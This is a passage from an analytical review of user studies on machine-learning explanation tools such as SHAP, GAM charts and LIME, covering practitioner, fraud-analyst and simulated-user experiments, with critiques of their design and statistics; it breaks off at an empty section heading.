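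This could mean that people trusted the charts too much, but it could also mean that they ignored them. Many participants explained their deployment ratings by intuition and experience. One of them liked the performance figures and would have deployed the model to see if it worked. Such a person hasn't placed too much trust in an explanation. Their decision would have been the same without one, which is also bad news for the tool but calls for a different remedy. (And failing to detect a difference between groups doesn't prove that there was none.)

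The confidence ratings are better evidence of over-trust. The true and false charts described the same models, so only the charts were at fault. Participants' confidence that the explanations were reasonable did not differ between the groups, but confidence in the model fell among those shown the false charts. They seem to have believed the charts and blamed the model, though they had no notebook and no way to check.

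The survey also included questions about reading the charts that had correct answers. GAM users scored higher than SHAP users, felt more confident and reported less mental effort, whether the charts were true or false, though the two groups again saw different models. Participants could pick an answer from a chart without understanding it well. When the team asked what the score axis meant, only 5.6% of participants could describe it accurately for explanations of single predictions, and only 1.9% for each of the other two types of chart. About half got it entirely wrong.

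More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings, but the effect was small. The paper describes experience and confidence in the explanations as "strongly negatively correlated", though the correlation was −0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation.

### An experiment with a control group

Unlike the earlier studies, the 2024 experiment included people without a tool. It was based on the theory that practitioners have limited time and attention, so they stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough. Economists and psychologists call this satisficing, which is part of a wider theory called bounded rationality. If so, a ready-made chart could make people's understanding worse by giving them a plausible answer before they have looked at anything else.

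Kaur and colleagues describe a conflict between internal and ecological validity in controlled studies of practitioners. An experiment needs the same set-up and measurements for everyone, but practitioners have their own ways of working and combinations of software, some of which are incompatible. In an open-ended notebook, people can work much as they usually do, but researchers can't record each answer or the time spent on each question. A survey records both but gives participants no access to the data, which was the weakness of the 2020 survey.

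As a compromise, Kaur and colleagues combined an online survey with a notebook that ran in the participant's browser. Participants explored the data and model in the notebook while answering questions in the survey, which recorded their answers, timings and use of hints. Kaur and colleagues think this resolved the problems with internal and ecological validity but reduced external validity, since the set-up suits only this task and these participants. They overstate the ecological validity, because although the notebook was a familiar kind of workspace, it still contained someone else's data and a model that nobody was going to use.

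The 119 participants worked with the Adult Income data again, with the age flaw and the two education columns. Two groups received static charts, one from a GAM package and the other from SHAP. Two others received interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard with the GAM and Google's What-If Tool with SHAP. These tools let them filter records or edit a person's details and see how the prediction changed. The control group had a model but no ready-made explanations. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data, so they could not choose their predictions after seeing the results.

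| Group | People | Minutes on questions | Correct answers | Mental effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25 | 19.7 | 59.2% | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| GAM charts | 24 | 3.9 | 44.2% | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 4.6 | 42.4% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 3.3 | 40.9% | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| What-If Tool | 23 | 4.6 | 41.7% | 4.7 | 3.5 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants using the static charts took five times less time and were 17% less accurate than the control group. The time figure fits the GAM group, but the SHAP group took a little under a quarter of the control group's time. The accuracy figure is a difference in percentage points, 16.8 for SHAP and 15.0 for the GAM. Participants answered only five questions, so the difference is less than one question per person.

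The scores are more worrying than the gap, because all four groups with a tool scored between 41% and 44%, and random guessing would score 40% on average. Each question had five possible answers, and two counted as correct. One was the accurate answer, and the other happened to be right but could also be reached through a common assumption about income.

The same arithmetic weakens the direct evidence for satisficing. Kaur and colleagues expected people with static charts to choose plausible answers, and they did, but three of the five options counted as plausible, including two that were wrong. Random choices would be 20% accurate, 60% plausible and 20% plainly inaccurate. The SHAP group's answers were 26% accurate, 55% plausible and 19% plainly inaccurate. The GAM group chose plainly inaccurate answers 10% of the time, somewhat less often than chance. Only the control group clearly differed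 from chance, with 55% accurate answers and 39% plausible ones.

Participants who trusted a misleading chart too much and drew the obvious wrong conclusion could produce the same totals as participants who guessed because they mainly wanted the $25 gift card. The totals alone therefore don't show whether anyone was guessing.

The time difference is also hard to interpret. Control participants had to find, write or adapt code to get an explanation, which takes time regardless of how carefully they think, and saving that time is one purpose of a tool. The control group's times also varied widely (mean 19.7 minutes, standard deviation 17.3), so a few very slow participants may have raised the average considerably. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that the time people spent exploring the data before each answer was particularly hard to record.

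The control group also had access to some explanations. The team worried that people would give up, so it supplied a link to a package that explains single predictions and put some ready-made code in the hints. For a question about what the model had predicted for one person, the hint contained the chart that the other groups saw from the start. The experiment therefore compares explanations people had to work for with explanations they were given, and it doesn't show that practitioners are better off without explanations.

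The control group also used about twice as many hints as the groups with static charts, and the hints helped with interpretation. Hints can't fully explain the control group's higher score, because people with interactive tools used at least as many and did no better than those with static charts. Interactivity mostly made the tools tiring to use, and participants complained about the number of colours, switches and clicks. Kaur and colleagues had expected it to make people think harder.

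A more likely reason for the control group's advantage is that its members read documentation and wrote code far more often than the others, and someone who has to produce a chart learns what went into it. However, the groups differed in several ways, including the model they used. The control group used XGBoost and the SHAP groups used LightGBM, both of which are based on decision trees, while the GAM groups used a GAM. Kaur and colleagues say that the XGBoost and LightGBM outputs matched, but the GAM comparison has the same weakness as in 2020.

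People with more experience of machine learning or the tools were no less likely to satisfice. Those who answered correctly tended to be less confident in their answers (a correlation of −0.25) and more inclined to think that the data contained errors (0.30). These correlations were modest and came from an exploratory analysis, which can't show whether doubt led people to better answers or whether people who knew more also had more doubts.

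### Experts and novices

To look more closely at experience, Naqvi and colleagues gave 12 experts and 11 novices data on Titanic passengers, an XGBoost model that predicted who survived, and SHAP charts. Participants described their usual methods, explored these materials in a notebook while thinking aloud, and then answered ten multiple-choice questions. The sessions lasted 68 minutes on average, and participants received $40.

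Novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and experts 74.2%. Both groups were about equally confident, at roughly 6 out of 7. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the difference in scores more to working style than to ability. They say novices studied every SHAP chart closely and remembered the details, while experts looked at one example, skimmed the similar ones and relied on their own reasoning.

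Parts of this account fit the evidence. For some of the questions, people had to tell one type of SHAP chart from another, or interpret colours and ranges of values. Novices asked about these things during the session. They also spent a larger share of their time on the SHAP tutorial, 12.1% against 8.7%, or about eight minutes against six in an average-length session. People who have just read the instructions will have an advantage on a test with many questions about chart details.

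But both groups spent almost the same share of their time on the charts, 31.6% for novices and 32.1% for experts. If novices read more exhaustively, they did it without taking longer. Memory may also matter less than the researchers suggest, because participants could return to the charts before answering, and one novice described doing this every time. An expert's reasoning should have helped with the other questions, which asked why the model had misclassified someone or what would happen if a passenger's details changed. Naqvi and colleagues report only overall scores, but separate scores for each type of question would test the explanation. If it is right, novices should outscore experts on questions about reading charts but not on questions about the model's mistakes.

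The difference between the novices' and experts' scores could easily be due to chance. It amounts to two-thirds of one question, and scores varied widely within each group (standard deviations of 16.4 and 17.3 points). Naqvi and colleagues report no significance test, but a standard calculation from their figures gives a 95% confidence interval from about 8 points in the experts' favour to 21 points in the novices' favour.

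The novice and expert groups are also less distinct than their names suggest. Naqvi and colleagues classified participants using a 31-question test of AI literacy, with a threshold of 67% for experts, then adjusted the classification after the opening interviews in what they call rare cases. But their list of participants shows that seven of the eleven novices scored above the threshold, one of them with 93.55%, and that one expert scored 45.16%. More than a third of the participants were therefore placed in a different group from the one their score indicated. The interviewers' judgement may have been more accurate than the test, but then the grouping depends mainly on that judgement. Nobody in either group was older than 30, and the experts averaged less than two years' job experience.

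The observations are more informative than the scores because they show that not all participants trusted SHAP too much. Novices often treated SHAP as the truth about the model, and some based their answers on it alone. Experts asked how it calculated its values, wrote their own code to check the results, and often ignored it. But several experts who saw signs of bias in the charts wrongly blamed SHAP, when the problem lay in the data or the model. Only two recognised that SHAP had helped to reveal the problem. In a study that measured only excessive trust, the experts who blamed SHAP would have counted as successes.

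### Who was taking part

Naqvi and colleagues had to discard their first round of participants and recruit again. They had advertised on LinkedIn and on machine-learning forums on Reddit, and received 400 responses with high scores on the literacy test. But they found that most of those they interviewed knew much less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. They also dropped self-rated AI literacy as a measure because almost everyone gave themselves a high rating.

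For the second round, the researchers recruited through university newsletters, professional groups and personal contacts. They received 290 responses, of which 108 qualified, and 23 people completed the study. Participants had to keep their cameras on. Most of the fraud would have gone unnoticed if the study had consisted only of the test and an online questionnaire.

This casts some doubt on the 2024 experiment, which recruited online through Reddit, Twitter, Discord and similar channels. Participants qualified by rating their own machine-learning experience as at least 2 out of 7. The team removed seven people for answers that looked like spam, but held no interviews. The experiment's questions refer to 2022 as the present, so chatbots were probably less of a problem than they were for Naqvi and colleagues. But people may still have exaggerated their experience to get a gift card, which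 would help to explain why four groups scored about as well as chance. The control group came from the same channels and did better, but its task required code, so people who couldn't write any may have been more likely to leave. However, the group ended up no smaller than the others.

Controlled studies need many participants to detect modest differences. Recruiting online is the easiest way to find them, but it is also how researchers know least about who is answering. We can be fairly sure that the eleven data scientists in the 2020 study were who they said they were, because they all came from a company mailing list and met the researchers in person.

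### Over-trust or the conditions of the study?

Someone who misses a fault in unfamiliar census data, when the reward is a $20 lunch coupon, might catch it in a fraud model she has to defend to her manager. Kaur and colleagues accept that paying for good performance might have improved their results, although they think the sums would have to be large for people with full-time jobs. They cite a maze-solving experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which changes to the task, the payment and the difficulty of the explanations reduced over-reliance.

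Low stakes explain carelessness well. They don't explain as well why one SHAP user took the trouble to test the age effect and was reassured by the result, or why people trusted a package because it was popular, since it would be just as popular at work. Low stakes alone also can't account for the differences between the five groups in 2024, which all had the same payment and nothing else to gain. They may have made the differences larger, though, because a bored participant could finish in four minutes with a chart but would have to do at least some work without one.

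Unfamiliar data could matter more. The eleven participants in 2020 rated their familiarity with the Adult Income data at 2 out of 7 on average. A practitioner who had prepared the data herself might remember filling in the missing ages with 38 and understand the spike immediately. Or she might have thought this was a good way to fill them and see no reason to reconsider. Experts in the 2026 study said that with data from an unfamiliar field they would look for earlier work or ask someone who knew the subject. Both are hard to do in a session of about an hour with a researcher watching.

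Short sessions also test people when they are least familiar with a tool. Naqvi and colleagues saw novices misread the more complicated charts at first and improve before the session ended. Some of the misunderstanding in all three studies may come from this unfamiliarity. A few weeks of use might correct it or make it habitual, and the 2020 team lists the lack of a longer study among its limitations.

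The best reply to these objections is that the planted flaws came from practice. The 2020 team took all six from problems that working data scientists had described, and noted that they agree with earlier research on common pitfalls. This is good reason to believe that practitioners encounter such flaws, and it makes the study much more relevant than one with arbitrary errors.

The study is weaker evidence of how often practitioners miss these problems at work. The six interviewees could describe them because they, or someone they worked with, had noticed them. Practitioners do therefore find such faults, but a question in a notebook doesn't capture how they find them or how long it takes. The interviews also can't reveal faults that nobody found. The team chose the exact form of each flaw, and gaps in a real dataset are unlikely to affect exactly a tenth of high earners and nobody else.

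Kaur and colleagues suggest running similar studies inside organisations whose practitioners all use the same set-up. That would keep a common basis for comparison, and researchers would at least know that their participants were practitioners.

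## Simplified tasks compared with experiments on the real task

A practitioner who correctly answers a researcher's questions about a chart may still be no better at finding faults in a model. To check, researchers have to compare the simplified task with the real one. The clearest comparisons involve a different kind of user, someone who makes decisions using a model's output but did not build the model and can't change it, such as a fraud analyst deciding whether to let a payment through.

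This limits what we can conclude about practitioners from the results. A fraud analyst wants to know whether a particular payment is fraudulent, while the practitioner who built the model wants to know whether the model has a fault. If the same feature appears in the explanations for nine payments out of ten, it hardly helps the analyst tell those payments apart, but the builder could learn from it that the model relies too heavily on that feature. Explanations that don't help analysts could therefore still help practitioners. Experiments with either group have much the same design problems, though.

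### Guessing the AI's answer

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed online crowd workers 24 photographs of plates of food. For each plate, the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered this question and got a quarter of the plates wrong.

In the first experiment, 183 people did a proxy task. They saw the true fat content and an explanation, and guessed what the AI would answer. In the second, 102 other people did what the researchers call the actual task, which was to answer the question about fat themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw the recommendation alone, and 18 had no help from the AI.

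Each participant who received explanations saw two kinds. One showed four other plates that the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Either could expose a mistake. For example, the ingredient list might include avocado and bacon when the photograph showed apples and beets.

| | Guessing the AI's answer | Answering the question about fat |
|---|---|---|
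| Explanation that most people trusted more | Similar plates (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Explanation that most people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Correct answers overall | 64% with either | 74% with explanations, no significant difference between the two kinds |
| Correct answers when the AI made a mistake | 40% with plates, 41% with ingredients | 63% with plates, 48% with ingredients |

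People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. In the actual task, they also preferred the explanation that was worse at helping them catch the AI's mistakes. A designer who had asked people doing the actual task which explanation they liked would have chosen the ingredient lists and ended up with more undetected errors. (One who had relied on the proxy task would have chosen the similar plates, and been right by luck.)

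The evidence about measured performance is weaker. Overall accuracy did not differ between the explanations in either experiment, so the proxy task gave the right result on that measure. But it did not reveal an important difference in how well people caught the AI's mistakes. These results cover only one pair of explanations for one task, so they can't show how often proxy tasks mislead. Buçinca and colleagues did repeat both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

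The researchers suggest that the tasks differ in how much attention they demand. Guessing what the AI will say requires studying the explanation. Someone judging the food can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation, and is more likely to do so if the explanation takes effort to understand. Participants in the proxy task did find the ingredient lists more demanding than the similar plates. This would explain why people with ingredient lists accepted the AI's mistakes more often, though the researchers didn't measure attention directly.

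Explanations did help in the actual task. People who saw them answered 74% of the questions correctly, compared with 68% for those who saw only the AI's recommendation and 46% for those without an AI. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so people with explanations did about as well as they would have by always agreeing with it.

Buçinca and colleagues also asked eleven people, mostly graduate students, to think aloud while doing the actual task. Eight preferred the similar plates, as in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that having to talk made participants think harder about the explanations. Differences between these participants and the crowd workers could also explain the result. If the researchers are right, the practitioners studied by Alvarez-Melis and colleagues and by Naqvi and colleagues, who also thought aloud, may have read the charts more carefully than they would have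 in their own work.

### Fraud analysts and real payments

Judging the fat content of food with a simulated AI is an "actual" task only in comparison with more simplified ones. The experiment in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) was much more realistic. It used professional fraud analysts, real payments to an online retailer and the model that the fraud-prevention system already ran. This is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded evaluation.

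The model gives each payment a risk score. The system normally approves low-risk payments and declines high-risk ones automatically, and analysts review those in between. Three analysts, all experienced users of the system, together reviewed 1,300 past payments from this middle band. They saw the first 200 with only the transaction data, the next 200 with the model's score as well, and the last 900 with the data, the score and an explanation.

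The explanations came from SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, with 300 payments for each method. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case, and TreeInterpreter is made for models built from decision trees. All three explanations used the same format, listing the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it.

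The analysts were most accurate with the data alone, at 62%. With the score, they were faster, but their accuracy fell to 51%, about the same as random guessing, since half of the payments were fraudulent. With explanations, their accuracy was between 57% and 60%.

Later papers cite this result in opposite ways. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, say the study found that explanations produced a statistically significant increase in accuracy. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, cite it as finding that LIME and SHAP led to lower accuracy than the raw data. The direction of the effect depends on whether explanations are compared with the score or with the raw data, and Jesus and colleagues found neither difference statistically significant.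 They may have contributed to the confusion by writing in their abstract that all the explanations improved accuracy over the score, without mentioning significance. Pooling the three kinds of explanation gives a somewhat stronger result, with a p-value of about 0.06 in a rough calculation from their figures.

Analysts were less accurate when they saw the score, but the drop was significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.08). Part of it also came from chance differences between the samples. The reported error rates imply that 46% of payments were fraudulent in the data-only condition and 53% in the score condition. Analysts approved most payments in both conditions, so they made more errors in the sample with more fraud. If half the payments in each condition had been fraudulent, the same error rates would give accuracies of about 60% with data only and 53% with the score, a gap of 7 points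 instead of 11.

### The same task with a more realistic design

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same company, the same three analysts and the same kinds of explanation, but changed the parts they thought differed from the analysts' ordinary work or weakened the test.

| | 2021 experiment | 2022 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud | 50%, by selecting payments | 15%, the real rate |
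| Main outcome | Accuracy and related error rates, and time | Revenue lost through wrong decisions, and time |
| Choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Fake explanations | None | Two kinds, random and irrelevant |
| Payments per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 with | 500 |
| Questions after each decision | Only about explanations | The same in every condition |
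| Interviews afterwards | None | With all three analysts |

Analysts made 3,500 decisions, one for each of 500 payments in each of seven conditions. The random explanations listed features picked at random from the model's full set. The irrelevant ones listed true but useless facts, such as the last two digits of the IP address or whether the amount contained a 4. If analysts did better with SHAP than with no explanation, but did just as well with the random or irrelevant explanations, the improvement couldn't be due to the information SHAP provided.

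The new outcome measure is called percent dollar regret. Accuracy treats all mistakes alike, but a retailer loses more from some than from others. The researchers consulted the analysts and looked at past data to estimate the costs. Take a legitimate purchase of $100. Approving it brings in $100 now and an estimated $300 in later purchases, so it is worth $400. If the analyst blocks it, there is a 50% chance of losing the sale, an expected loss of $50, and a 10% chance of losing the customer's later purchases, an expected loss of $30. Blocking it therefore costs $80. Approving a fraudulent payment of $100 counts as a loss of $300, to cover the goods, the fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. With these values,

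regret = (0.8 × B + 3 × F) / (4 × L),

where B is the value of the legitimate payments that analysts blocked, F is the value of the frauds they approved, and L is the value of all legitimate payments. Lower is better. An escalated payment counts as a correct decision but adds ten minutes to the time.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | Regret, 2022 |
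|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With random explanations | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant explanations | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

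This time, the score made analysts faster and more accurate. Adding explanations to the score improved neither accuracy nor regret, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The fake explanations did about as well as the real ones. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that the explanations added anything useful to the score for this task.

Of the seven conditions, LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret. Analysts with LIME blocked fewer legitimate payments than those with only the score (8% against 12%), but they also caught fewer of the frauds (39% against 49%), and missing a fraud costs more than blocking a legitimate payment. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they don't show that LIME is harmful, but they do show that accuracy and regret can rank the same results in opposite orders. At a fraud rate of 15%, an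 analyst who approved every payment without looking would be 85% accurate, which is higher than any condition in the table.

### Which changes mattered

The 2022 team made all the changes at once, so nobody can be sure which one changed the conclusion. But some explanations fit the numbers better than others.

The new outcome measure can't be the whole reason, because both papers report accuracy and that differs too. The most obvious candidate is the share of fraud. We can estimate its direct effect by keeping the analysts' 2021 error rates and changing only the mix of payments. With 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been 77% with data alone, almost exactly the 2022 figure, and between 78% and 81% with explanations. So the artificial mix explains why accuracy was so much lower in 2021 and why it was highest with data alone.

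But it doesn't explain why the score went from harmful to helpful. By the same calculation, accuracy with the score would have been 72%, still lower than with the data alone, but in 2022 it was actually 82%. The analysts must have behaved differently. With the score, they caught a quarter of the frauds in 2021 and about half in 2022, when they also blocked fewer legitimate payments.

Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial mix may have misled the analysts, who judge a payment partly by how much fraud they expect to see. That is plausible, but it would have affected the data-only condition too. Analysts could also escalate difficult cases and have them counted as correct, which must have helped a little, but they escalated only 2% of payments when they had the score. Practice may have mattered more, since by 2022 the same three people had already been through an experiment with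 the scores and explanations.

The 2021 result for the score may also have been unusually bad by chance. To measure agreement, the researchers had all three analysts review some of the same payments, about 25 in each of the first two conditions. With the score, the analysts agreed no more often than chance would predict, though Jesus and colleagues warn that the shared set may have been too small.

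In both experiments, the analysts always saw the data alone first, then the score, then the explanations, a weakness that a more realistic task doesn't fix. The researchers assigned payments to conditions at random but didn't vary the order of the conditions, so any effect of practice or boredom is mixed up with the effect of the tool. In the 2022 experiment, SHAP was the first kind of explanation the analysts saw and the fake ones were the last. Amarasinghe and colleagues think this could be why the analysts were slower with SHAP than with the random explanations, as they seem to have got better at ignoring explanations.

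The speed figures include the ten-minute penalty for escalating a payment. Analysts escalated 5.9% of payments with data alone and 2.2% with the score, which added an average of 35 and 13 seconds per payment, respectively. About 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved were therefore due to fewer escalations rather than quicker reading. The penalty accounts for only about 6 of the 16 extra seconds that analysts took with SHAP.

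Finally, the 2022 experiment could have missed a modest improvement in regret, because only about 75 of its 500 payments (15%) were fraudulent, and most of the costly mistakes involve those 75. The team also tried many other cost estimates and never found a significant difference between conditions. This rules out the objection that they picked the wrong costs, but the sample is still small.

### When explanations might help

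Explanations improved accuracy in the food experiment but not in the second fraud experiment. Both experiments compared explanations with the AI's output alone, so their results can be fairly compared, even though one used crowd workers and the other used professionals.

The most likely reason for the different results is that users could check different things. Someone who reads "bacon" under a photograph of beets can immediately see that the AI has made a mistake, without knowing anything about AI. An analyst who reads that the billing address raised the risk score learns which information on the screen the model relied on, but still has to decide whether the address is suspicious. The analysts already had all the transaction data, and Amarasinghe and colleagues think the model may have picked up the same signals as the analysts. The model's predictions for these payments were also uncertain,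 and its explanations may be least useful in such cases.

The analysts' comments in the interviews fit this. One said that explanations could point to parts of the data worth a closer look. They wanted to check explanations easily against other data and their team's past decisions, and to see how accurate similar explanations had been before. One got faster by ignoring explanations that didn't make sense, while another checked every explanation carefully. The researchers suspect that the analysts did some of this checking only because they were in an experiment, in which case explanations would take less time in ordinary work.

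Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Lundberg and colleagues in which five anaesthesiologists used records of past operations to judge the risk of hypoxaemia, a dangerous lack of oxygen in the blood. They did better with a system that gave a prediction and a SHAP explanation than with their own knowledge alone. But no condition gave them the prediction without the explanation, so the prediction could account for all of the improvement. This is a real possibility, because in the second fraud experiment the score helped but the explanations didn't.

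Even that experiment differed from the analysts' ordinary work. They reviewed past payments, so their decisions couldn't make a customer lose a purchase, and one analyst found it much less stressful because there were fewer payments to review in the time available. In their jobs, analysts also get regular feedback on their mistakes and instructions from managers about what to prioritise, for example during the Black Friday rush. With feedback, they might have learned to use the explanations better, or learned sooner to ignore them.

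### Liking an explanation and benefiting from it

Asking people whether an explanation helped takes far less work than measuring whether it did. In the second fraud experiment, analysts who had only the score said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time. This rose to 36% with LIME, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 27% with SHAP, although the increase with SHAP was not significant. The analysts also rated the information they were given as better. But their decisions did not improve, and they did not escalate fewer payments, although we would expect people who really felt more certain to escalate fewer.

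The analysts rated the random and irrelevant explanations much lower, so they could recognize bad explanations, but this made no measurable difference to their results. Such ratings may show which explanations are reasonable, but a reasonable explanation can still be useless for making the decision.

Ratings can also change with the question. In 2021, LIME was the least popular of the three methods, especially when the researchers asked whether the explanation had sped up the decision. Jesus and colleagues think this was because LIME's explanations were repetitive. They drew on only 34 of the model's 111 features, and one feature appeared in 90% of them. A year later, the questions were about the decision and the available information rather than the explanation itself. This time, the same three analysts were most confident with LIME and gave the highest ratings to the information provided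 with it.

Even an empty explanation may satisfy people. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught chess tactics to online participants using a program that recommended moves. Some participants got no explanation. Others got an empty one, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which they could already infer from the recommendation. A third group got a useful one, for example that the move forks the king and rook (attacks both at once). According to Lukassen and colleagues, users in this line of research rated the empty and useful explanations as equally satisfying. A study that compares a new tool only with no tool, and asks only about satisfaction, could therefore produce a good result for almost any tool.

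### Simulated users

Because experiments with real users can be expensive and simplified tasks can mislead, researchers may turn to simulated users, which are programs that receive the same information as participants and do the task in their place. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe earlier work in which Chen and colleagues used a neural network as the user to compare explanation methods. Chen and colleagues found LIME best for predicting how a model's output would change, whereas a user study by Hase and Bansal had favoured a different method. Nofshin and colleagues object that such comparisons don't show why one method does better, so the results are of little use for the next task.

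They therefore compared properties of explanations rather than explanation methods. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does, robust if it changes little between similar cases, and sparse if it mentions few features. Their simulated user was a very small decision tree, which learned a task from ten worked examples and then answered test questions. The tree did best with faithful explanations when detecting whether a model had used a forbidden feature, and with robust ones when predicting how a change in the input would affect the output.

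The team then gave the same tasks to people, disguised as medical decisions about aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Of 287 recruits, 156 passed the comprehension checks. The simulation had predicted 17 differences between explanations. Seven of them held for the participants, and none were reversed. Among the top half of performers in each group, 13 of the 17 held.

These results moderately support using simulations to decide what to test first, which is all that Nofshin and colleagues recommend. The 13 out of 17 is weaker evidence than it looks, because selecting the best performers afterwards makes each group more uniform and differences easier to detect. The team also deliberately included test questions on which the simulated user had succeeded with one explanation and failed with the others. But the groups were small, with a median of ten people, so some real differences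 may have gone undetected. When the team put people under time pressure to test a prediction about limited attention, none of the five predicted differences was significant across all participants.

The people in this study did simplified tasks, including guessing the model's output, the type of task that had misled researchers about preferences in the food experiment. The study therefore tested whether the simulation's results carry over to people doing simplified tasks, but not whether those people's results carry over to real decisions.

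Language models can both do tasks and answer questionnaires, so they can stand in for more kinds of participant. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) used seven language models as participants to repeat a human study of two kinds of explanation. The original study asked people to rate explanations, predict an AI's decisions and say how confident they were. The subject was either familiar (whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving) or unfamiliar (whether a chemical was safe). The two best models reproduced six of the nine statistical results.

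Bombassei De Bona and colleagues describe this as replicating most of the conclusions, but they could identify the best models only because they already had the human results. They couldn't have chosen by size, because the smaller of two Llama models matched the human results more closely than the larger one. A team with a new tool and no human data wouldn't know which model's results to trust, or which third of the findings to ignore. The original study may also have been in the models' training data. The models date from 2024, and the results may not hold for newer ones.

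Lukassen and colleagues tested whether highly rated explanations are useful. A model forecast a household's weekly electricity use, SHAP explained each forecast, and a language model turned the SHAP values into a short text. In the team's earlier work, texts produced this way had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for quality. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, acting as the users, made 2,730 judgements about the forecasts, some with the texts and some without. The texts did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the five tasks.

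For at least two of those tasks, this is weak evidence. The language models had to say whether the forecast was off by less than 5%, 5–15%, 15–30% or more. The error was 5–15% in 29 of the 60 weeks, so always choosing that answer would have scored 48%. The language models scored between 36% and 48%, whatever information they had. If a user can't do better than a fixed guess, the task is a poor test of whether an explanation helps.

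In a different task, the researchers altered the input data for some weeks so that the forecasts became unreliable, for example by making earlier winter consumption look far too low. The language models flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without the text, but only 15% with it. The text described the SHAP values for the false data accurately and made them sound sensible. It also slightly reduced false alarms on the unaltered weeks, from 5% to 1.7%, so it seems to have made the language models more willing to call any forecast reliable.

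Lukassen and colleagues also argue that the mere presence of the texts raises confidence. When they swapped in texts written about other weeks, average confidence was 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.95 with the correct texts and 3.81 with none. The increase from no text to the wrong texts narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). They acknowledge that the experiments need repeating with people and think the effect could be larger in humans. However, confidence is a particularly risky measure to take from simulated users, because in the 2024 replication the language models' responses matched those of human participants least closely on confidence.

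## Observing practitioners on their own models

A few research teams have watched practitioners use an interpretability tool on their own models, usually for about an hour. The most detailed accounts date from 2017 to 2023. Newer ones are hard to find. A brief search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none, though some may well exist.

### Three tools and the people who tried them

Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) developed ActiVis, a tool for looking inside neural networks, at Facebook. It draws a grid with a column for each neuron (one of the network's many small units) and a row for each input or group of inputs. Darker cells mean stronger activations, and a group's cell shows the average. If three messages asking for a taxi activate a neuron at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, their shared cell shows 0.6, so the grid doesn't show that the third message activated the neuron much less than the others.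 After a researcher at Facebook asked for more than averages, the team added a plot in which every input is a separate point.

*Symphony* (Bäuerle, Cabrera and colleagues, 2022) presents a set of interactive charts that practitioners at Apple could combine in a notebook or on a web page. Most of the charts show data rather than a model's workings, but some use a model to examine the data. To find duplicate images, for example, Symphony uses a neural network to compute a list of numbers for each image, then looks for images with nearly identical lists.

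*Zeno* (2023) describes a model-testing tool, not an interpretability tool. Practitioners use it to divide test data into groups and compare how well the model does on each, which shows where the model fails but not how it arrives at its outputs. The study still belongs here because it used much the same method as the other two.

Kahng's and Bäuerle's teams each got access to practitioners and their data by working at the same company as the practitioners. Kahng and colleagues held design sessions with more than 15 Facebook employees and built ActiVis into the company's platform for training models. Developers had to add only three function calls to a model's code, and a link to ActiVis appeared when training finished. This avoided the problem with different data types that had led Alvarez-Melis and colleagues to supply a model. Bäuerle and colleagues held design sessions with ten teams at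 Apple, then chose three of them for case studies. One participant in the Zeno study ran the tool on the cloud server that already held the data and models, which might also satisfy a cautious employer.

| | ActiVis | Symphony | Zeno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3 engineers and data scientists | 3 teams, with one main participant each | 4 people |
| Material | Their own text-classification models and data | Two teams' own data, and teaching datasets for the third | Two models in development by the participants, a breast-cancer model under audit, and public images from Stable Diffusion |
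| Length of session | 60 minutes, including 20 minutes of questions | 60 minutes | About an hour |
| Evidence | Think-aloud comments, audio and some video | Think-aloud comments and team feedback | Think-aloud comments and suggestions |
| Action on the model or data | One participant decided to change training settings | One participant selected duplicates to remove later | None reported |

Only five of these ten sessions clearly involved someone examining a model they were developing: the three at Facebook and two with Zeno. One of the Apple teams produces datasets for others, and another teaches courses. The remaining team, which works on accessibility, looked only at its data, and its participant asked for a way to examine the model too.

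### What the participants found

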